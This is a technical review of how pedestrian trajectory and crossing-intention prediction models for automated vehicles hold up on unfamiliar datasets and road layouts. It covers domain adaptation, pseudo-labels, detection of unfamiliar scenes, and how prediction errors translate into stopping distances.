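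Crossing-intention models have a simpler task than trajectory predictors. They use a short video taken from a car to estimate whether a pedestrian is about to start crossing. Most researchers test them on two video collections, PIE and JAAD. PIE contains six hours of continuous footage from Toronto in clear weather, and JAAD contains 346 short clips from North America and Europe in varied weather.

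Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, trained eleven such models on one collection and tested them on the other. The models ranged from networks that look at a single image to networks that combine video, body posture and position. All of them did considerably worse on the other collection, and some did worse than random guesses based on how many people cross. The ranking also changed. General-purpose video networks did about as well as models designed for crossings, although they had done worse in the usual tests.

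One of the usual measures here is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted crossers who do cross) and recall (the share of actual crossers the model identifies):

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Gesnouin and colleagues also averaged the outputs of three versions of each model, one trained on PIE, one on all of JAAD and one on a smaller part of JAAD. For I3D, a general video network, the F1 score on PIE was 0.60 with the PIE version alone and 0.49 with the average. On all of JAAD, the score was 0.61 with the version trained on it and 0.51 with the average. Both averages included a version trained on the collection being tested, so the F1 score could drop further with only a version trained elsewhere.

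In PIE, 28% of the pedestrians cross, so a model that predicted "crossing" for everyone would have a precision of about 0.28, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.43. I3D's 0.49 is not far above that, and three of the eleven averaged models scored below 0.43.

The models' confidence also became less reliable. A common correction, temperature scaling, rescales a model's probabilities so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. With this correction, the average gap between I3D's confidence and its accuracy was 4.2 percentage points on familiar data, but 8.5 points when the team averaged the three versions. A vehicle could not safely rely on such a model to become less confident whenever it became less accurate.

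PIE and JAAD differ in many ways besides road layout, including how large pedestrians appear in the image, the lighting, and how much other objects hide people. Pedestrians cross in 28% of cases in PIE, 19% in all of JAAD and 62% in the smaller part of JAAD. A model that has learned how often people cross in one dataset will therefore be wrong in another, even if the streets look alike.

Four years later, Landry and Akhloufi (2026) ran a milder test in *TrajFusionNet+*. They trained a single model on PIE and JAAD together and then tested it on each, so neither dataset was unfamiliar. The F1 score was still lower than when they trained a separate model for each. Part of the drop came from removing vehicle speed from the joint model's inputs, which they did because JAAD lacks exact speeds. They also measured the effect of removing speed from the separate models, so this part of the drop can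 be separated from the rest.

| Tested on | Separate model | Separate model without speed | Joint model without speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, F1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| JAAD, F1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

More than half of the loss on PIE came from the missing speed, while three-quarters of the loss on JAAD came from training on both collections together. The joint model had more examples to learn from, so the remaining loss suggests that the separate models had learned patterns specific to their own collection, which helped in the test but would not help elsewhere. Landry and Akhloufi also suspect such overfitting.

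After joint training, an older recurrent network in the same comparison predicted "crossing" for everyone in JAAD, which gave it a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20. Its F1 score was 0.33, compared with 0.63 when it trained on JAAD alone.

Like DiVR, TrajFusionNet+ contains a scene graph. The graph links the pedestrian to the nearest points of the road and the pavement, the centre of the road area, two vehicles and two other pedestrians, but it has no lane information. Removing the graph from the separate models lowered F1 by only 0.01 on each collection. In the joint test, TrajFusionNet+ beat its graph-free predecessor by 0.08 on PIE but scored 0.01 lower on JAAD. The two models also differ in other ways, so the graph may not be responsible for the gain on PIE.

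### Models with rules of motion built in

*Human Trajectory Forecasting with Explainable Behavioral Uncertainty* (Yue, Manocha and Wang, 2023) reports the sharpest contrast between two models in an unfamiliar setting. The team tested predictors on the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos from 20 scenes, after training them on either that dataset or ETH/UCY. One predictor, Y-net, is a neural network with no explicit rules of motion. The team's own NSP-SFM and its successor, BNSP-SFM, combine neural networks with a formula for the forces that act on a walker. The errors are in pixels, for the best of 20 forecasts.

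| Model | Trained on Stanford scenes, ADE / FDE | Trained on ETH/UCY, ADE / FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Y-net | 7.85 / 11.85 | 30.59 / 51.43 |
| NSP-SFM | 6.52 / 10.61 | 6.65 / 10.60 |
| BNSP-SFM | 6.46 / 10.49 | 6.55 / 10.59 |

Y-net's ADE almost quadrupled, while the errors of the two force models hardly changed. According to Yue and colleagues, even the models trained on Stanford videos were tested on new scenes from that collection. A new layout alone therefore did not cause Y-net's failure. The new collection also differed in scale, surroundings and walking patterns.

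The force models treat a pedestrian as an object that the destination attracts and that other people and obstacles repel. The destination has the strongest effect. If g is the destination, p the current position, v the current velocity and τ the time left, its pull is

$$F_{goal} = k\left(\frac{g-p}{\tau} - v\right)$$

The fraction is the velocity needed to arrive on time. If the destination is 6 m away and 4 seconds are left, the person needs to walk at 1.5 m/s. If they are walking towards it at 1.2 m/s, the term in brackets is 0.3 m/s. A network learns k, which sets how strongly they speed up.

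This rule adapts to scale, so if every distance in the picture doubles, the required speed in pixels doubles too. A network without the rule may learn that a normal step is a fixed number of pixels, which would be wrong when the camera is higher or lower. This could explain some of Y-net's loss, but the team did not test it.

The force models also may not have coped with the change entirely on their own. They need a destination before they can predict a path, and a separate, pre-trained network supplies it. When the team left only the pull of the destination in NSP-SFM, its errors on the Stanford scenes were 6.57 and 10.68 pixels, almost the same as with all the forces. Nearly all of its accuracy therefore depends on the destination network. Yue and colleagues write that they trained all the models on ETH/UCY for this test, but do not say whether this included the destination network. The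 FDE barely changed after training on different data, from 10.61 to 10.60 pixels, as one would expect if the destinations had stayed the same. If the destination network had already learned from Stanford videos, Y-net was at a disadvantage.

On a two-lane road, the force rule would help only if the model put the destination on the correct pavement. If it predicted a stop after 3.5 m, the formula would end the predicted path in the middle of the road. Yue and colleagues say the two main sources of error in their newer model are wrong destinations and sudden stops. When a person stops suddenly, as pedestrians often do at a kerb, the forecast overshoots the destination and circles around it.

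Tests on vehicles somewhat support the idea that built-in rules help. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) compares three predictors that were about equally accurate on familiar data. Each was trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo scenes, then trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2. The smallest predictor, which also had the most assumptions about motion built into its design, transferred best in both directions.

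All three models did poorly when trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, even though Waymo is the larger dataset. Which dataset is used for training and which for testing can therefore matter as much as the amount of training data. This result provides little evidence about the effect of road layout alone, because the datasets come from different vehicle fleets and differ in how much past movement they provide and how far ahead the models must predict.

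The constant-velocity baseline relies entirely on a built-in rule, which is that people keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. It had a much smaller error than a trained network at the unfamiliar Hotel scene. But a built-in rule helps only where people follow it, and someone about to step off a kerb does not keep a constant velocity.

### Large errors without a change of place

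A model can be off by about a metre even in a familiar place. In *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the PINNS dataset from public street cameras at four places, including crossroads in Wyoming and Tokyo and a street in Surat Thani, Thailand. They kept only footage in which pedestrians and vehicles interacted closely. They trained and tested Trajectron++, an established network for mixed traffic, to predict movement 4.8 seconds ahead from 3.2 seconds of observation.

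The network's ADE for pedestrians was 0.96 m and its FDE was 1.93 m. Its published ADE on the five ETH/UCY scenes ranges from 0.22 to 0.71 m. The ADE of 0.96 m is close to the roughly 1 m in the two-lane test, but here the network had trained on PINNS itself. The team divided the recordings into three parts and tested on each part after training on the other two. They do not say whether they kept each place within one part, so the network had probably trained on every street in the test.

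Peng and colleagues attribute the high error mainly to the complexity of the encounters, in which pedestrians and vehicles pass within a few metres of each other without keeping to separate parts of the road. The small size of the dataset (457 pedestrians) may also contribute, as may errors in converting video positions to ground positions. The researchers did this conversion without exact camera measurements, which introduced an average error of 0.28 m. Much of that error shifts a whole path in the same direction and so affects the forecast less, but any part that varies from frame to frame makes a pedestrian's speed look irregular.

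PINNS therefore measures how hard some streets are to predict, not how well a model transfers to them. Some of the error on two-lane crossings may also arise because those streets are hard to predict. But the FDE was twice the ADE on PINNS and only about one and a half times the ADE in the two-lane test, where a larger share of the error was present from the start of the prediction. The two tests may therefore have similar average errors for different reasons.

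### Where the results agree and clash

Scores on familiar data are a poor guide to which model will do best elsewhere. The eleven crossing-intention models ranked differently when Gesnouin and colleagues swapped the datasets. Y-net's error was 20% higher than NSP-SFM's when both were trained on the dataset used for testing, and 360% higher when they were trained on another. The three vehicle predictors in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* did about equally well on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data. DiVR losing its lead over GIMO on two-lane roads fits this pattern, so it looks less like a peculiarity of the CREATTIVE3D recordings.

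Studies disagree on whether adding recordings from another source helps. Training on PIE and JAAD together made crossing-intention models worse on each dataset. Training on the German and Japanese recordings together slightly improved the path predictions of Zhang and colleagues, lowering the average ADE from 0.446 m to 0.432 m. The way the data were collected may explain the difference. The German and Japanese recordings were made with the same virtual street and the same kind of equipment, so combining them added little besides new people. PIE and JAAD differ in nearly every respect, and a model trained on both has to handle those differences as well.

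The results also differ on whether extra information helps. The German and Japanese models transferred better with more inputs at the moment of stepping into the road, and Wayformer kept its advantage from map and traffic information when conditions changed. In the two-lane test, however, precise information about the road gave DiVR no advantage, possibly because the edges of the two-lane road lay outside what it had trained on, while the extra inputs in the German and Japanese study had similar values in both countries. An input can improve transfer if its meaning and range stay the same, but if they change, it can have no effect or even make transfer worse.

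In the tests closest to a change of layout, minADE rose by 13% on the Waymo road layouts and collisions rose by 27% for the simulated pedestrian. These losses are moderate compared with the 61% to 97% rise in ADE that Franco Gallo's team found between tests on unseen people and tests on two-lane roads. Their models had trained only on single-lane roads, so they had no examples of how behaviour changes with road width, while the models in the other two tests had trained on varied roads. That may explain the larger loss, but differences in tasks, models and measures could also explain it.

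### Why the errors can't be ranked together

Percentages seem to offer a way round the different units. The table puts some of the results side by side.

| Test | What changed | Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franco Gallo and colleagues, DiVR-Hom | One lane to two | ADE, one forecast | 0.513 m | 1.011 m | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues, path in Japan | Country, same road | ADE, one forecast | 0.465 m | 0.468 m | 1% |
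| Yue and colleagues, Y-net | Whole collection | ADE, best of 20 | 7.85 pixels | 30.59 pixels | 290% |
| Yue and colleagues, NSP-SFM | Whole collection | ADE, best of 20 | 6.52 pixels | 6.65 pixels | 2% |
| Navarro and colleagues, Wayformer | Crowding | ADE, best of 6 | 0.922 m | 1.131 m | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | Street map | Collisions | 7.5% | 9.5% | 27% |

The percentages depend on the starting error. If a new road adds 0.5 m to the error of every forecast, the error rises by 100% for a model that starts at 0.5 m and by 50% for one that starts at 1 m. A 27% rise in collisions also can't be compared directly with a 23% rise in distance error, because the collision rate counts only outcomes that hurt someone, while ADE counts every deviation from the true path equally.

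Errors in pixels are also hard to convert to metres, because the distance a pixel covers depends on the camera. A rough conversion is possible for the Stanford videos. When Yue and colleagues count collisions between predicted paths, they treat a person as a disc with a radius of 7.5 pixels in those videos and 0.2 m on ETH/UCY. If both discs represent the same body, a pixel covers about 2.7 cm, and Y-net's ADE rose from about 0.2 m to 0.8 m. But the team chose the radii so that real pedestrians would almost never collide, not to measure the scale of the videos, so the true distances could be quite different.

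Combining several measures into one score can hide a drop in accuracy. Navarro and colleagues calculate a stability score, where 1 means a model did as well on the altered split as on a random one. The network MTR scored 0.991 on the split by crowding, even though its minADE was 24% higher on the held-back scenes than on the familiar ones. The score averages five measures, including the rate at which predicted paths collide with other road users. That rate fell by 39%, probably because the team had removed many road users from the scenes. Without the collision rate, the score would have been about 0.93.

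Best-of-N scoring can completely hide the effect of moving a model to a new place. Suppose nine out of ten people cross at a familiar kerb, but only one in ten crosses at a new kerb, and the rest wait. A model trained at the familiar kerb outputs two forecasts, "crosses" as the more likely one and "waits" as the alternative. Each forecast is exactly right for people who do what it predicts and has an ADE of 3 m for the others. Scoring only the more likely forecast gives an average error of 0.3 m at the familiar kerb and 2.7 m at the new one. Best-of-N scoring uses the better forecast for each person, so the average error is zero at both kerbs.

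## What makes a predictor hold up better on an unseen crossing?

Adding recordings of the missing condition to the training data reduces the error most. When no such recordings exist, two simple measures have worked better than most elaborate ones. Researchers can rotate the training paths, and they can have the network correct a constant-velocity forecast instead of predicting the whole path. Nobody has tested these remedies on a change from one lane to two, so the evidence comes from changes of task, scene or city.

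### More varied training data

Franco Gallo and colleagues measured the effect of task variety. They trained five models on simple tasks, in which participants only had to walk somewhere, and then again on simple and complex tasks together. The table gives the ADE in metres.

| Model | Complex tasks, trained on simple only | Complex tasks, trained on both | Simple tasks, trained on simple only | Simple tasks, trained on both |
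|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.135 | 0.668 | 0.652 | 1.063 |
| TRACK | 1.270 | 0.682 | 0.515 | 0.916 |
| GIMO | 1.135 | 0.589 | 0.509 | 0.617 |
| DiVR-Hom | 1.172 | 0.470 | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| DiVR-Het | 0.910 | 0.506 | 0.604 | 0.484 |

Training on both simple and complex tasks cut the error on complex tasks by 41% to 60%. GIMO and the two DiVR models then predicted complex tasks about as well as they had predicted simple ones after training on simple tasks alone. So most of the original error came from a lack of complex examples in training, and the complex tasks were not inherently much harder to predict.

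Four of the five models got worse on simple tasks, though. Error rose by 78% for TRACK and 63% for the MLP, but only 6% for DiVR-Hom, and DiVR-Het improved by 20%. A likely reason is that people approach the kerb similarly in both kinds of task, then walk on in one and stop to press a button in the other. A model that receives only past positions has to compromise between the two, whereas DiVR's scene graph contains the button and the traffic light.

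Training on both simple and complex tasks reduced DiVR-Hom's ADE on complex tasks from 1.172 to 0.470 m, or by 60%. Franco Gallo's team describes the benefit as a 20.6% improvement, from 0.592 to 0.470 m, but those figures are the errors of the same trained model on simple and complex tasks respectively, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of training.

Training on more varied recordings did not always reduce error, even on the type of walk that was added. When the team added recordings with simulated low vision, the error on low-vision walks fell to 0.560 m for both DiVR models, from 0.669 m for DiVR-Hom and 0.615 m for DiVR-Het. It rose for the other three models, with the largest increase for the MLP, from 0.648 to 0.852 m. The team does not report the size of each training set, so differences in the amount of data may account for some of these changes.

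No one has run the same comparison for lanes. It would add some two-lane walks to the single-lane training data and test on other two-lane walks. If the effect were the same for lanes as for tasks, the error would fall from about 1 m to 0.5 or 0.6 m. That result still wouldn't show how well the models work on a three-lane road.

### Virtual recordings of dangerous crossings

Recordings from real traffic contain few close encounters between pedestrians and cars, and staging them would be unsafe. *JaywalkerVR* (Mukoya, Weng and colleagues, 2024) collected such encounters in virtual reality. Eighty people wearing headsets took part in four scenarios. In one, they crossed a two-lane road away from any marked crossing, with cars coming from both directions. In the others, they walked around parked cars, crossed at a four-way stop and passed the entrance to a car park.

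The team first trained the AgentFormer network on nuScenes, a dataset recorded by vehicles in real traffic, and then trained it further on the virtual recordings. The errors below are for the best of ten forecasts, and the collision rate measures how often the predicted paths of different road users collide.

| Test scenes | ADE before | ADE after | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
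| Real traffic, general | 1.230 m | 1.441 m | 0.128 | 0.119 |
| Real traffic, close encounters | 1.271 m | 1.135 m | 0.317 | 0.302 |
| Virtual scenes | 1.140 m | 0.932 m | 0.327 | 0.286 |

The second row is the most useful because it shows that virtual recordings improved forecasts of real encounters, reducing the error by 11% and the collision rate by 5%. But the error in general traffic rose by 17%, probably because the further training used only virtual scenes and overwrote some of what the network had learned from ordinary ones. Mixing nuScenes recordings into the further training might limit this increase. Mukoya and colleagues consider the close encounters more important for safety, which is reasonable, but a vehicle spends most of its time in ordinary traffic.

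The results are not broken down by scenario, so it is unclear how much the two-lane recordings contributed. Those recordings are still the closest match here to the data the single-lane models lacked.

### Unlabelled paths from the new place

Sometimes researchers have a few seconds of recorded movement from a new place but no record of what people did next. Adjusting a model with such data is called unsupervised domain adaptation.

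An early method for pedestrians, from 2022, made the network's internal descriptions of the old and new places more alike. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Trajectory Prediction via Transferable GNN*, treated the five ETH/UCY scenes as separate places and trained on one at a time, which gives 20 combinations of training scene and test scene. Their graph network summarises the movements at each place as a list of numbers, the vector c, and training minimises

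$$L = L_{pred} + \frac{\lambda}{D}\,\lVert c_{old}-c_{new}\rVert^2$$

L_pred is the prediction error at the old place, where the true paths are known. For each observed time step, c contains the D features that the network computes. The second term penalises differences between the two summaries, which pushes the network towards features that both places share. With λ = 1, the average ADE was 0.96 m for the best of 20 forecasts, compared with 1.22 m for the best existing networks. With λ = 10 it was 1.31 m, so too much alignment made the forecasts worse than those of the best existing networks.

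The gain may be due more to poorly tuned competing networks than to alignment. Huang, Tompkins and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction*, retuned one of those networks, Social-STGCNN, and trained it without any data from the test scene. Its error was 0.89 m, lower than the aligned network's.

#### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's own forecast, which later training treats as the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *STraj* (2025), used pseudo-labels to move predictors of road traffic between Miami and Pittsburgh. From Miami to Pittsburgh, the method works as follows:

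1. The researchers train the predictor on Miami recordings with known outcomes. They hide some of the other road users and lane segments, and the network learns to reconstruct the missing information. When they hide mostly nearby road users they hide mostly distant lanes, and the other way round, so that enough information remains.
2. The predictor forecasts paths for road users in Pittsburgh. These forecasts are the first pseudo-labels.
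3. After each pass through the data, the program compares the new forecast for each road user with earlier ones. It uses the pair only if the two point in similar directions and at least one has high confidence. The more confident forecast becomes the label for the next pass, and it counts for more if the two agree closely.
4. The predictor trains on the true Miami paths and the remaining Pittsburgh pseudo-labels together. An extra term in the loss makes its internal descriptions of road users with similar paths more alike, whichever city they are in, and separates those with different paths.

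The table gives the ADE in metres over three seconds, with one forecast per road user. The last column shows the error of a predictor trained on true paths from the new city.

| Predictor | Change of city | No adaptation | With pseudo-labels | With true paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | Miami to Pittsburgh | 2.32 | 1.96 | 1.50 |
| HPNet | Miami to Pittsburgh | 2.05 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| LaneGCN | Pittsburgh to Miami | 2.68 | 2.89 | 1.72 |
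| HPNet | Pittsburgh to Miami | 2.74 | 2.56 | 1.64 |

When models trained in Miami were adapted to Pittsburgh, pseudo-labels closed 44% of the gap between using no adaptation and using true paths for LaneGCN, and 77% for HPNet. In the other direction, they closed only 16% of the gap for HPNet and made LaneGCN's average error worse, although its final error improved slightly. The team attributes the difference to Miami's data, which have more road users and lane segments, spread more evenly across scenes, so models trained there adapt more easily. Moving from single-lane to two-lane roads is more like moving from Pittsburgh to Miami, because the training data are less varied than the new setting.

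Pseudo-labels can average out a model's random mistakes, but a mistake that the model makes every time looks consistent and passes the check. On a wide road, a model that always predicts people will stop after one lane would produce confident, stable and wrong labels. The check would not even separate that forecast from a correct one, because it uses cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two paths and largely ignores their length. If one forecast has a person walk straight across at 1.3 m/s for five seconds and another has them stop after 3.5 m, the similarity is 0.97, above the threshold of 0.87.

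#### Pseudo-labels for pedestrians

Poibrenski, Nozarian and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware pseudo labels for domain adaptation in pedestrian trajectory prediction*, applied the idea to the same 20 ETH/UCY combinations. They used two copies of the SGNet network, a teacher and a student. The teacher produces pseudo-labels, the student learns from them, and the teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's.

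The team judges how reliable a pseudo-label is by running the teacher 20 times with random parts of the network switched off. Each label is weighted by 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of its 20 forecasts, so a label with half the spread gets four times the weight. The team found that forecasts with a larger spread had larger errors on average, but many forecasts with a small spread were still wrong.

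They added the parts of the method one at a time and measured the average error for the best of 20 forecasts.

| Version | ADE |
|---|---|
| SGNet, trained on the old scene only | 0.69 m |
| With random switching-off when forecasting | 0.65 m |
| With pseudo-labels as well | 0.60 m |
| With rotated training paths as well | 0.39 m |
| SGNet, trained with true paths from the new scene | 0.25 m |

Pseudo-labels reduced the error by 0.05 m, and rotation by 0.21 m. Rotation is also much simpler, since the team only turned each training path by a random angle of up to 60 degrees either way, which needs no data from the new scene. They did not test rotation without pseudo-labels, so the split between the two is approximate. Rotation probably helped because the main walking direction differed from that in the training data, as it did in Schöller's test at the Hotel scene.

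Pseudo-labels are more useful when tracks break off early, for instance because the recording vehicle drives past the pedestrian or another car blocks its view. A fixed camera that follows someone for eight seconds records both the three-second observation window and the true path over the next five, which is what the model has to predict. With complete tracks, it is simpler to train on the true paths, and the last row of the table suggests that it also works better.

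### Training for places nobody has recorded

Domain generalisation means preparing a model for new places without any data from them. One approach is to train on several datasets and align them with each other, in the hope that what they have in common will also hold elsewhere.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Aligned Network for Generalized Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, align two training datasets at every time step. A recurrent network reads each person's path one position at a time and updates its internal state, which also reflects the people nearby. At each step t, the method adds up the states of everyone in a dataset to get a vector S, and penalises the distance between the two datasets' vectors:

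$$L_{align} = \sum_{t}\lVert S_{1,t}-S_{2,t}\rVert$$

Training minimises this together with the ordinary prediction error. A network that aligned only the finished paths could miss differences that appear partway through and later cancel out.

In the main test, the team trained its network on the Stanford drone videos and the movements of NBA basketball players, then tested it on ETH/UCY. The best of its 20 forecasts had an ADE of 0.23 m, compared with 0.36 m for the best competitor. When the team trained the same network on ETH/UCY, the error was 0.21 m, so the unfamiliar scenes added only 2 cm. In the same comparison, the error of SocialVAE, an earlier network, rose from 0.24 to 0.49 m.

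Alignment accounts for only a small part of this result. Without it, the error was 0.27 m. With both alignment and the part of the network that handles nearby people removed, the error was 0.30 m, still lower than the best competitor's. The underlying network and the two very different training datasets seem to matter more.

Alignment can do little when all the training data come from one road layout. Dong and colleagues state that their method needs at least two source datasets, since the distance between a dataset and itself is always zero. Researchers could split single-lane recordings by participant or by task and align the parts. The model would then learn to ignore differences between people or tasks, but it would learn nothing about how to treat a wider road, because road width would be the same in every part.

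Alignment could make predictions worse even when the training data includes both kinds of road. It favours features that look the same in both datasets, but road width differs between them and affects how people behave. A model that learned to ignore width would lose information it needs.

#### Starting from constant velocity

Huang's team studied the harder case, in which a model trains on one scene only. They build a simple rule into the network, as the force models tested on the Stanford videos do, but their rule needs no destination. The network starts from a constant-velocity forecast and predicts only the corrections to it:

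$$\hat{v}_{k} = (p_t - p_{t-1}) + \Delta_k$$

Here v̂_k is the predicted movement during step k, the bracket is the last observed movement, and Δ_k is the correction. If a person's last step was 0.65 m and the network predicts a correction of −0.10 m, the predicted next step is 0.55 m. The basic speed and direction therefore come from the person's own last movement, not from the training scene.

The team tested the rule on two networks and the same 20 combinations of scenes. They compared it with augmentation, which here meant rotating, flipping and reversing the training paths.

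| Version | Social-STGCNN, ADE | SGCN, ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.89 m | 0.71 m |
| With augmentation | 0.83 m | 0.59 m |
| With constant-velocity start | 0.49 m | 0.44 m |
| With both | 0.40 m | 0.43 m |

The constant-velocity start lowered the error more than augmentation did for both networks, and it adds almost no computation.

A second measure handles bends in the path. During training, the program makes five constant-velocity forecasts, one straight ahead and the others turned to either side by up to 60 degrees, and uses the one closest to the true path as the starting point. The network then doesn't have to model turns caused by the layout of the scene. This reduced Social-STGCNN's average error from 0.49 to 0.44 m. About 85% of the gain came from the models trained on ETH, by far the smallest of the five scenes, so the measure may be most useful when there is little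 training data.

Most surprisingly, Social-STGCNN predicted the real scenes better after training only on computer-generated people (an error of 0.47 m) than after training on real people in one scene (0.89 m). The computer-generated people walked in straight lines at steady speeds between 0 and 5 m/s. Huang and colleagues conclude that a wide range of speeds matters a great deal. The result also means that the network had learned patterns from the real recordings that increased its error in other scenes.

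It is unclear whether the network is needed at all. Schöller's constant-velocity formula with random changes of direction had an error of 0.28 m on the same five scenes, also for the best of 20 forecasts. That is lower than both the averages in the table above and the 0.39 m that Poibrenski's team achieved with pseudo-labels and rotation. The teams may have prepared the recordings differently, so the comparison is not exact. But of the methods tested on these scenes, only the network from Dong's team clearly beat the formula.

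Another of Huang's tests supports this. The team trained Social-STGCNN on one real scene and tested it on simulated pedestrians walking in a straight line at 1 m/s. The network's error was 1.12 m with augmentation alone and 0.28 m when the constant-velocity start was added. The constant-velocity formula alone would have made no error, so all of the 0.28 m came from unnecessary corrections by the network.

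At a two-lane crossing, the starting rule would prevent a forecast from starting at the wrong walking speed. But if the network has learned from single-lane roads to apply a correction of −0.65 m per step once a person is 3.5 m past the kerb, that correction would cancel the person's movement, and the forecast would still stop in the middle of the road. The network would also have to learn from its training data when people waiting at the kerb set off.

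### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

A vehicle could also try to detect when a scene is unfamiliar and then rely less on the forecast. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) proposes a detector that can be added to a trained predictor without changing its forecasts.

The difficulty is that the size of the forecast error is unknown until the future arrives. The detector therefore makes a forecast that it can check immediately. It splits the observed path in half and predicts the second half from the first, using the predictor's own encoder and a small additional network. If h is the input to the last layer of that network and L_past is the error on the second half, the warning score is

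$$S = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_{past}}{\partial h}\right\rVert$$

The length of the gradient measures how sharply the error would change if the network's internal description of the scene changed slightly. A large gradient means the description fits the observed movement badly.

The team reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. All the tests concern vehicles.

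| Test | What was unfamiliar | AUROC | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts recordings | New cities, rain and snow | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Argoverse recordings | Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Argoverse recordings | Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Argoverse recordings | High speeds | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Simulator, merging | A crash one second later | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simulator, intersection | A crash one second later | 96.1% | 67.9% |
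| Simulator, roundabout | A crash one second later | 95.8% | 91.1% |

The gradient is essential to the method. Using the error itself as the score on the Shifts recordings gave an AUROC of 51%, about the same as guessing. A hard but familiar manoeuvre can produce as large an error as an unfamiliar one.

An AUROC of 71% is too low for a dependable alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raises a false alarm in 10% of familiar scenes would catch only about 31% of unfamiliar ones. With an AUROC of 96% and the same false-alarm rate, the detector would catch about 89%. But the high figures come from a simulator in which the detector had to recognise an approaching crash, which is a different problem from recognising a new kind of road.

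In the Argoverse results, unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes, and the results varied more between runs. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training had not worked properly after they removed so many recordings. To use the score as a warning in a vehicle, engineers would need to know in advance whether a high or a low score indicates an unfamiliar scene.

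The calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds, fast enough to run with every forecast. After a warning, the vehicle could slow down, switch to a constant-velocity forecast, or plan for the person both stopping and walking on. It could also save the recording for later training.

At a two-lane crossing, the warning might come too late. A pedestrian approaching the kerb moves much as people do at a single-lane road, so both halves of the observed path look familiar. The path becomes unfamiliar only when the pedestrian enters the second lane, almost three seconds after stepping off the kerb. An earlier warning would have to come from the predictor's information about the street.

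### When only single-lane recordings exist

Mixed training and pseudo-labels both need data from a two-lane road, and alignment needs data from at least two kinds of place. If only single-lane recordings are available, the remaining measures change how the model uses them.

Rotation and the constant-velocity start are the obvious measures to try, because both take little effort and have reduced errors in models trained on a single scene. With DiVR or GIMO, researchers would have to rotate the street along with the path so that the person still crosses the road in the same place. Replacing absolute positions with changes in position, as Schöller's team did, would stop the model from memorising places in the room. However, none of these measures gives the model an example of a wider road.

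Artificially widening the roads in the training data could help a predictor on wider crossings. Researchers could cut each recorded crossing in the middle, insert 3.5 m of steady walking, and move the far pavement and everything beyond it by the same distance. At 1.3 m/s, this adds 2.7 seconds, or about five extra positions when positions are recorded twice a second. Researchers would also need to add 2.7 seconds of plausible car movements and traffic light states. The success of Huang's computer-generated walkers suggests that such simple data might help, but nobody has tried it on crossings. The model would learn that a crossing can take longer, but not that people wait for larger gaps at wider roads or that some cross lane by lane, because the original recordings contain neither behaviour.

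A vehicle with the lane count in its map can check, without a learned detector, whether the predictor's training data included crossings with that many lanes. If not, it can treat the forecast with caution before the pedestrian reaches the kerb.

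## What does an error of this size mean for an automated vehicle?

For a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s, an error of 1.47 m along the walking direction changes the predicted arrival time by 1.1 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 9.4 m in that time, almost its stopping distance. But 1.47 m is the average error for a position five seconds ahead, and a car makes many new forecasts in five seconds. The danger depends on the car's speed, the direction of the error and whether later forecasts correct it.

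### From metres to stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

$$D = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is its speed, t_d is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 6 m/s², a car at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) travels 4.2 m during the delay and 5.8 m while braking, or 10 m in total. These values assume a dry road and good tyres. The conversion to time also assumes that the whole error lies along the walking direction. A purely sideways error would not change when the person reaches the far side.

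The table uses the same formula for higher speeds and for gentle braking at 2 m/s². Each time is how long before reaching the crossing the car must react.

| Speed | Distance covered in 1.1 s | Hard stop | React at least | Gentle stop | React at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.4 m | 10 m | 1.2 s before | 22 m | 2.6 s before |
| 50 km/h | 15.7 m | 23 m | 1.7 s before | 55 m | 4.0 s before |
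| 72 km/h | 22.6 m | 43 m | 2.2 s before | 110 m | 5.5 s before |

On a slow street, a car can avoid a collision if it detects the danger just over a second ahead. A five-second forecast mainly helps it slow down smoothly there. On a faster road, the car must rely more on the later part of the forecast, where errors are usually larger.

### Errors towards the road and away from it

A second lane also makes the later part of the forecast more important. Suppose each lane is 3.5 m wide and a car 1.9 m wide drives in the middle of it. With 0.3 m added on each side for the pedestrian's body, the car's path is 2.5 m wide. A person who steps off the kerb at 1.3 m/s is in that path from 0.4 to 2.3 seconds later if the car is in the near lane, and from 3.1 to 5.0 seconds later if it is in the far lane. Only the first 2.3 seconds of a forecast made at the kerb affect whether the car hits the person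 on a single-lane road, but the last two seconds matter most for a car in the far lane.

The same 1.47 m can be dangerous or merely inconvenient:

| What the person is about to do | Forecast too far forward | Forecast too far back |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the car's path | The car brakes too early | The car may drive on as the person steps in front of it |
| Leave the car's path | The car may drive on with the person still in front of it | The car waits too long |

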